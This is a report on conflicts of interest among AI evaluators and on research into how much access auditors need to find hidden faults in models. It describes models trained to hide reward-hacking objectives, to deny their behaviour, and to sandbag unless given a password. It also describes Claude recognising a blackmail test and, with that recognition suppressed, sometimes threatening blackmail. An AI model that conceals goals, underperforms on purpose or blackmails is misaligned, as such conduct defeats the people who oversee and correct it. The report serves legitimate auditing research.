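We can write the choice of an auditor who cares only about money as a condition. Let b be the chance that someone back-checks the report, and P the penalty if the report turns out to be false. Let r be the chance that an honest report loses the client, and V the value of that client's future business. Hiding a fault costs the auditor b × P on average, and reporting it costs r × V. The auditor gains by reporting the fault only if:

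b × P > r × V

Suppose an honest report has a 50% chance of losing a client worth $2 million. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million on average. If there is a 20% chance of a back-check, the penalty for a dishonest report must exceed $5 million to deter it. A small evaluator may not have $5 million, in which case a fine wouldn't be enough, but the threat of losing its right to audit might be. The table changes one assumption at a time.

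| Situation | r | V | b | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.2 | $5 million |
| Back-checks are rarer | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.05 | $20 million |
| Back-checks miss half of the faults | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.2, but only 0.1 in effect | $10 million |
| The auditor also has $20 million of other business with the client | 0.5 | $22 million | 0.2 | $55 million |
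| A third party chooses the auditor, so honesty rarely loses the client | 0.05 | $2 million | 0.2 | $500,000 |

The last row resembles the new system in Gujarat. Factories could not dismiss their auditors, so r was close to zero and a small penalty could be enough. The most and least accurate auditors differed in pay by only about $350 per audit, although auditors may also have feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

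The condition leaves out unconscious bias. An auditor who sincerely believes that a model has no fault isn't weighing whether to report one, so a higher penalty will at best make them check more carefully. Lowering r or V should reduce both deliberate and unconscious bias, because it gives the auditor less reason to favour the client.

### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator whom a lab chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat under the old system. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that professional rules and the threat of being struck off may not be enough to overcome this conflict. Other features of the experiment are harder to reproduce.

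The main difficulty is the back-check, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. If one team concludes that a model hides no goals and another concludes that it does, both may be honest. Fining the first team would punish an honest disagreement as if it were a false report, and evaluators might copy one another's methods to protect themselves. Because evaluating a model leaves more room for judgement, unconscious bias is also a bigger worry in AI than it was in Gujarat.

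Back-checks could start with the claims about AI that are easier to check. A second team could rerun a fixed set of hacking tests on the same saved version of a model, or look up whether the lab ran a test before release. Even then, a low score from the first team might mean that it was less skilled at drawing out the model's abilities.

Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad findings. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. Where no regulator can penalize an AI company in a comparable way, more honest audits might better inform the public without making the models safer.

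Finally, Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 firms worked in the two regions, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. But few organisations can test a frontier model, and an embedded evaluator needs time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they must first learn a client's affairs. That seems sensible for AI too, though it would also give the auditor and the lab more time to grow close.

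### Who pays the people who evaluate AI models

Accenture's work for Anthropic comes closest to the old system in Gujarat. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Accenture would test models and their safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

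Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). The deal runs for three years, and the companies did not disclose its financial terms (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). Accenture uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other customer, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

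In the condition above, V therefore includes much more than the evaluation fee, and outsiders can't calculate it. Accenture could also lose money from an honest report even if Anthropic never punished it, because part of its business is helping other companies adopt Claude. A finding that Claude was dangerous could put those customers off.

Accenture does have reason to want to know about faults, because its customers would blame it if a model it had recommended caused serious harm. It is also less dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator would be. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal. The evaluation agreement also lets it work for other developers. But a firm's size may not protect its independence. Moore and colleagues point out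 that even when a large audit firm can afford to lose a client, the career of the partner in charge of that client may depend on keeping it.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need in order to be independent. According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and that its pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

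METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid financial ties to the labs. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own resources for its embedded work at Anthropic. This removes the fee as a source of bias, but critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who owns shares in a lab could influence an evaluator even if the lab pays it nothing. The criticism identifies a possible conflict of interest, but showing actual bias would require evidence from METR's reports.

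METR also still depends on the labs for access to unreleased models, which donors can't supply, although they could pay for its use of the models. The condition therefore still applies, with r as the chance that an honest report ends the access and V as the value of that access to the evaluator's work and reputation. Raising more money from donors would not reduce r or V.

A funder can also gain influence over the test itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the problems. Epoch then acknowledged that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to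 a large share of the problems and solutions, and Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them. Epoch's safeguard was a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, but readers who did not know about the arrangement had no reason to question whether OpenAI's access had affected the score.

Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Someone who used to work at a lab may still own shares in it. If those shares are worth $1 million and a damning report lowers their value by 10%, the evaluator who wrote it loses $100,000, no matter who pays for the audit. Accounting has rules against this, but people don't always follow them. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, by Bazerman and Lowenstein, describes how partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited,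 even though the rules clearly forbade it and the partners knew that regulators were about to look.

People also move between labs and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Experience at a lab helps an evaluator know where to look for faults. A move in the other direction is more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to annoy it during the audit.

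### Which remedies would work

A pooled fund pays evaluators with money from many companies or a government, so a lab could not cut an evaluator's fee after a bad report. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed pooled or state funding in June 2026. If contributions are voluntary, a lab that dislikes the results can leave the pool. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but evaluators would still compete to please labs if each lab picks its own evaluator.

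Having a third party, such as a regulator or an independent board, assign the auditor addresses the second problem, and the Gujarat results support doing so, at least when combined with other measures. The third party would need several competent evaluators to choose from, and each would have to meet the lab's security requirements. A lab could use those requirements to reject evaluators it disliked, so someone other than the lab should judge whether an objection is reasonable. Assignment would do little about Accenture's position unless the third party excluded firms with large commercial ties to the lab.

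A limit on income from one client lowers V. But in Gujarat, false reports were common even though a team with a full load of 15 plants would have earned only about 7% of its audit income from each. Duflo and colleagues explain that a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win other clients too. In AI, a strict limit may also be impossible to meet, because an evaluator paid only by five labs must get at least 20% of its income from one of them. A limit would work better for an evaluator that also had money from governments or donors.

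Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a lab and its auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after the Enron scandal, introduced a one-year restriction that covered only a few senior financial posts. Moore and colleagues consider this clearly insufficient because auditors at all levels take jobs with clients. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who leave a lab and then audit it, but this would need a counterpart for evaluators who want to join a lab. Talented people might avoid evaluation work, however, if it barred them from the field's best-paid jobs for a year or two.

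Disclosing conflicts of interest is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. In 2000 the US financial regulator tried to ban auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying, it settled for making companies publish the fees, which did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Readers who learn of a conflict struggle to judge how much to discount a report. Disclosure might even make auditors more biased, according to Martin's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. It would still have helped the FrontierMath mathematicians decide whether to take part.

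These remedies reduce the reward for leniency, but someone still has to check whether auditors report accurately. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI version would give auditors some models with a fault deliberately trained into them. The organiser could then compare each report with a known answer, which other AI audits lack, although an auditor might miss the fault because of limited skill or access rather than bias. Researchers have already built models with hidden faults to study how much access auditors need to find them.

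## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

To test how much access an auditor needs, researchers plant a fault in a model, so they know what a correct audit would find. They then give groups of auditors different amounts of access to the model and count how often each group succeeds. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They test the common belief that auditors who can only ask a model questions will miss too much.

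### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction ε of its replies, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that n replies in a row all look fine is (1 − ε)^n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs that number to fall to 0.05:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/ε

The last column of the table assumes a product that gives 10 million replies a day.

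| Rate of the fault | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Bad replies to users each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 10 |

If 30,000 replies contain no fault, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000. A program can easily send 30,000 queries, so for moderately rare faults the number of queries is not itself a serious obstacle.

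The assumptions are harder to meet. The auditor's questions have to resemble the ones users ask, so the result is little help in predicting how the model will handle attackers, who search for inputs that make it fail. The auditor also has to recognise bad replies. If their checking method misses half of them, they need about 6/ε queries instead of 3/ε.

A fault may also appear only when something triggers it. For example, a model might give dishonest praise only to people who work for one company. If one question in 10,000 mentions working there, an auditor who asks ordinary questions needs about 30,000 of them to see the fault, while one who suspects it needs only a few. A good guess can therefore save thousands of queries, and much of the dispute about access is about whether seeing inside a model helps auditors guess well.

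### The claim that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues point out that although one bad reply proves that a model has a fault, no finite number of queries can guarantee that it has none unless the auditor makes further assumptions. They think that studying the model's internal computations could provide the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of flattery. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, which is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of unflattering answers. However, a classifier can also fail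 because it is too weak, and success wouldn't show that the model flatters anyone. They acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

They also argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards failure, then choose the most effective changes. This works very well on images. Text is harder because a word can't change by a small amount, and they accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. That supports the case for white-box methods, but it also means auditors can sometimes use another model's weights when a company withholds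 its own.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) take a similar view and compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They describe sparse autoencoders as probably one of the most promising techniques for looking inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features that are easier for people to interpret, such as "criticism of government". Both papers mainly survey techniques and argue for more access. Researchers have to run audits with known answers to learn how many more faults an auditor would find with that access.

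### An auditing game with four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an audit as a game in 2025. They gave a language model an objective that involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and trained the model to conceal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through its programming interface did not. The team with the least access was therefore the only one to fail.

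This fits Casper and colleagues' claim, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was certain to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. If the true success rates were 50% without internal access and 80% with it, detecting the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 40 teams in each group. Nobody is likely to assemble 80 expert teams, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

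The game also doesn't separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the training data. An auditor who reads the training data might find a hidden objective without examining any activations.

In another game from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough for this either.

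### AuditBench and its 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each model one of 14 behaviours. For example, some defer to users who are wrong, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers.

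The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on conversations, many of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. The researchers then told the models trained on these documents that they were PRISM-4.

Many of the models confessed when asked. The researchers therefore collected confessions with an automated interrogator, rewrote them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Half of the models received a stronger form of this training, which also penalised the original confessions.

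The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change the form of the conversation. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. User sampling makes the model write what the user would say next, and text completion removes the chat format. In the "assisted" versions, a second AI model writes many varied prompts for the tool and runs them all.

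| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three assisted tools performed best, and none of them needs the weights. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders, which Tlaie and Farrell had considered promising, provided little benefit on any type of model.

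They did help in individual cases. On one version of a model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the agent discovered this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with assisted prefilling, and in 15 with assisted text completion.

Another behaviour had a trigger much like the one in the earlier example. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. With assisted user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent learned what to test. It then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Without a good guess about the trigger, an auditor would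 need thousands of queries to find it.

These results count against the idea that auditors always do better with deeper access, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. In the model that cheated on programming problems, for example, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. An experienced human might have used that clue better. The white-box tools only read or altered activations, so the experiment did not test fine-tuning or access to the training data, which may have mattered most in the four-team game.

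The successful tools also required more access than an ordinary chat account gives, because an auditor must control the exact text that reaches the model to prefill a reply or remove the chat format. A company could grant this control without exposing the model's weights. If the results hold for other models, it would be a small concession for auditors to ask for.

The success rates probably overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. It made ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, but a regulator would have little use for an auditor who reported ten suspicions when only one was true. The researchers also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise during normal training, because this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model. Nobody knows which of the 56 models is most like one with a real hidden fault. On the hardest models,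 which were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has a stake in whether outsiders need to see inside its models. The researchers released the models, the training data and the agent, so others can check the result.

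### Trading access against queries and computing power

If a company refuses to let an auditor see a model's internals, the auditor might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues designed a way to measure how much these make up for the missing access.

The "auditor" in their experiments is a small neural network called a probe. Its input is whatever the auditor may see, and its output is a verdict. The researchers vary three resources:

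- access, from the model's answer alone, through its numerical confidence, to its hidden layers (the successive stages of its computation), starting with those nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries
- compute, meaning the size of the probe

For each combination, they train the probe on examples with known answers and test it on new ones. They repeat this 64 times. The best scores, written as P(access, data, compute), form a surface, like the heights on a map. A contour line joins combinations that score equally well. If one contour passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. More of a resource helps the auditor only where it moves them to a better contour. A better probe might score higher, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources.

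The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0 |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x. If a model approves loans for 70% of one group and 55% of the other, Δ is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. Its score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap.

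More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mostly needs more of them. An auditor who subtracted one group's average from the other's would have a standard error of up to 0.1 with 100 queries and up to 0.01 with 10,000. If a company allows plenty of queries, keeping its weights private limits this kind of audit very little.

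In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, one that produces the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe has to tell honest responses from substituted ones. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this and scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

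With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was. Adding the confidence score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains traces of what the model was really asked. With a single query for each model, the probe did little better than chance even with access to every layer, and the benefit of extra queries levelled off at around 100.

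The result depends on how the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers substituted the most similar input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. The model was unsure about such inputs, so an auditor could detect the fraud almost perfectly from its confidence score. A more determined developer than the one in the experiment could also fabricate the hidden layers. An auditor with a second route to the model, such as an ordinary customer account, might not need access to the internals at all, because they could ask the same question there and compare the answers, much as the researchers in Gujarat re-measured the same chimneys.

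The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model had to label a simple statement as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. For example, Llama could correctly identify Bishkek as a city, but when told to give a wrong answer it replied that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe was given the question and the reply without the instructions, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

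| What the probe sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five earlier layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With one of the model's hidden layers and 100 conversations, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. The remaining layers added little, so a company could provide most of the benefit by sharing a single layer. Compute hardly mattered, since making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

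How well extra conversations made up for a lack of access to hidden layers differed between models. On Qwen, one layer and 100 conversations scored 0.98, against 0.88 for 3,000 conversations without hidden layers. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Mistral, the 3,000 conversations scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.85. A rule about access based on tests of Qwen would therefore require too much access to Mistral, or the wrong kind.

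The high scores also apply only to the type of lie in the training examples. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other types, such as claiming not to know the answer to a question about weapons when the user says they want to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the model deliberately answered a multiple-choice question wrong, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

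More data sometimes made this worse. With every layer available, the average score on unfamiliar lies rose slightly to 0.70 at 300 conversations, then fell to 0.67 at 3,000. The probe seems to have become better at recognising the lies in its training set but worse at recognising other lies. The researchers suspect that it may partly have detected traces of the instruction to deceive in the activations, which would be absent if a model lied without being told to.

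About half of the replies in the training data were lies, which also makes the task easier than a real audit. Suppose that only 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, and that a detector catches 95% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. It would flag about 510 replies, and an auditor would have to investigate all of them to find the 9 or 10 that were lies.

Goyal and colleagues found access to hidden layers decisive for detecting lies, while Sheshadri and colleagues found it of limited use in AuditBench. This apparent disagreement probably comes from what the auditor already knew. The lie detector was given a precise question and labelled examples of the answer, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to work out what was wrong. Internal access seems to help most when the auditor knows what to look for. This is a drawback because the most worrying faults may be ones that nobody has thought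 of.

### Documents, staff and time

In all of these experiments, access mainly means what the auditor can see of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, each of which a company can grant or withhold. For example, an evaluator could have complete documents but only three days to read them.

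They combine the first two into three levels, which describe what evaluators receive and are separate from the AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A very large advance, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

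The information given to evaluators can include the training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time they get ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues drew up the access levels from existing research and discussions with experts, so the levels provide terms for negotiating access. The researchers haven't measured how many more faults evaluators find at AL2 than at AL1.

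More information and time should help an evaluator. Evaluators who know what the company has already tested can look elsewhere, and those with enough time can rerun a surprising result, which also guards against exaggerating a model's dangers. But companies have reasons to refuse even modest requests. For instance, outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design, and employees have to spend more time supervising a longer evaluation.

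The four-team game comes closest to testing how much access to information matters, because auditors with the training data succeeded, but they also had the model's weights. AuditBench gave its agent a fixed amount of text to write, and Goyal and colleagues counted queries rather than days. No auditor in these experiments could ask an employee why the company had made a decision. Real investigations depend heavily on time and on answers from staff. When METR examined the Hugging Face break-in, for example, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices.

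Researchers could extend the experiments to cover documents fairly easily. They could plant a behaviour, then give some auditors the weights, some the training records and some both, which would separate the two advantages that the four-team game combined. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documents, deployment logs and the length of the audit to their framework. Staff would be harder to include because a planted fault stays the same in every run, while an employee can be helpful or evasive and may not know the answer.

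## Studies of model internals by researchers outside the labs

Researchers could run the experiments on access because companies had released the models' weights. Nobody could repeat them on ChatGPT or Claude without the developer's permission. Interpretability often requires changing a model's activations and running it again, which an ordinary account does not allow. Providing that access comes close to handing over the weights, so interpretability is the hardest part of an audit to open to outsiders. Most outside interpretability work uses models that anyone can download.

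### How outsiders examine a model

Downloading an open model's weights is free, but running a large model is expensive. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models existed by then, so cost and engineering, as well as secrecy, were probably limiting outsiders.

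The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models running on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and software called NNsight turns it into a list of operations. NDIF inserts these operations into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, the researcher sets three neurons (individual numbers among the activations) to a high value while Llama 3.1 8B completes the phrase "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

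Outside researchers also need tools for interpreting a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. Making these for a whole family of models takes substantial resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which required storing about 110 petabytes of data, provides them for every layer of the company's open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. A public demonstration on the website Neuronpedia, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), shows safety-relevant features in the largest model. One feature in the collection seems to represent online scams.

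Outside researchers depend on a lab for some of their best tools as well as for the models. Google chose to release such tools for Gemma but not for Gemini, its main commercial model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team behind the release has given basic research on these tools a lower priority. Nonprofits such as Transluce also build tools, but they can't supply the weights of a closed model.

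### From a wrong answer to a tested explanation

A commenter on Transluce's founding letter described using its tools to investigate why a Llama model answered zero when asked, "How many rs are in berry?" Transluce's interface showed the most active neurons, grouped by what they usually respond to. Some groups related to currency and Indian cities, which suggested that the model had read "rs" as the abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

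Suppressing the currency neurons provides evidence that they affected the answer, since they could have been active without affecting it. One success is still weak evidence, because disturbing a model can change its answer for unrelated reasons. A stricter test would use many different words and also suppress unrelated groups of neurons of the same size, which should leave the mistake in place.

Anyone can also test this explanation without seeing inside the model. If the abbreviation causes the mistakes, asking about "the letter r" should produce fewer of them. An auditor could form a hypothesis by studying an open model and then test it on a closed one with ordinary questions.

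Another commenter asked how Transluce's tools could work on closed models. Some of the tools are for studying behaviour instead of internals. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, by Schwettmann (2025) of Transluce, describes two. Docent turns a vague description of a behaviour into precise criteria and searches large numbers of transcripts for it. "Investigator agents" are AI systems that learn to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour, and one found a situation in which the open model Qwen encouraged a distressed user to injure themselves. An auditor can use such tools without access to the model's weights, but the tools don't explain what happened inside the model.

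### What outsiders have found

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute or the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team altered five copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best but could have odd habits meant to mislead investigators, such as overusing double negatives.

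A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes designed to detect signs of deception in the activations. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models. They therefore classified one model correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

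The probes were more useful than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but odd habits such as double negatives also triggered them, and the team struggled to decide which results to trust. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

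An auditor may be able to find out how dangerous a model could be by restoring its performance and testing it again, without establishing whether it was sandbagging. This requires permission to fine-tune the model but no understanding of its activations. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. They also had only one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, so they can't estimate how often each method would work.

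Other outsiders have studied a copy of the model that concealed an objective in the four-team auditing game. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made the copy from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They taught the model 52 supposed flaws in the programs that score answers during training, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and not to admit doing so. Anthropic published this work, and the researchers did not repeat the game with teams who didn't know the hidden objective.

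Automated questioning almost never produced an admission from the finished model. The researchers then tried a ready-made sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company that has since begun working inside OpenAI. They found a feature that was active both when the model added an irrelevant film recommendation and when it gave a number needless decimal places. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about the flaws. But the researchers already knew the objective, and an auditor who didn't might have ignored the feature because it responds mostly to technical subjects such as chemistry in the original Llama.

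Because the copy is public, others could extend the work. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, compares replies in which the model concealed its objective with replies in which it confessed. Across 3,573 pairs, 43 of the sparse autoencoder's more than 57,000 features were consistently more active during concealment. With that many features, an ordinary 5% significance test could flag nearly 2,900 by chance, so the analysis used a much stricter threshold.

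The pattern appeared in separate releases of the data, but only when the author measured the model's replies alone instead of whole conversations. Some of the features may also have little to do with concealment. A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, describes one feature as absent before the special training and another as related to stock phrases the model uses to describe itself. An honest model may use such phrases too, so a detector based on that feature could wrongly flag it, as the probes in the sandbagging game did with honest models.

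### Whether results on open models hold for closed ones

The sandbagging game, the copy of the auditing-game model and AuditBench all used Llama 3.3 70B. If a technique worked only on Llama, it would look equally good in all three.

The auditing-game model allows a rare comparison between a non-public original and an open copy. On the original, user sampling, one of the tools in AuditBench, revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples. Having the model continue a third-person description of "the assistant" revealed such information in 11.4%. With 100 samples, an auditor would have about a 70% chance of seeing a clue with the first technique and would almost certainly see one with the second. On the open copy, both techniques essentially failed. The two models had different base models, but the researchers also trained them somewhat differently, so the base model may not be the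 reason. Still, an auditor who chose techniques by trying them on the copy would have rejected two that worked on the original.

Lab staff can avoid this problem by studying the closed model itself. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists words that the model is inclined to use at some later point, even if it never writes them. It calculates a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

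word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer. J describes how, on average over many texts, a small change in them would change the activations near the end of the model. The function "norm" rescales the result, and U is the model's table for converting activations into words. To calculate J, a researcher needs the weights or a service that performs the calculation. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves J out, so using it means assuming that earlier layers represent concepts in the same way as the last one.

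The researchers applied the J-lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive, who is having an affair, plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The model may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Someone who saw only the original answers could not have discovered this.

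Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that open models' internal ability to tell tests from real use changes predictably with size. A trend across several sizes is a better basis for predictions about a closed model than a result from one model, but those predictions could still be wrong if the closed model's developer trained it differently.

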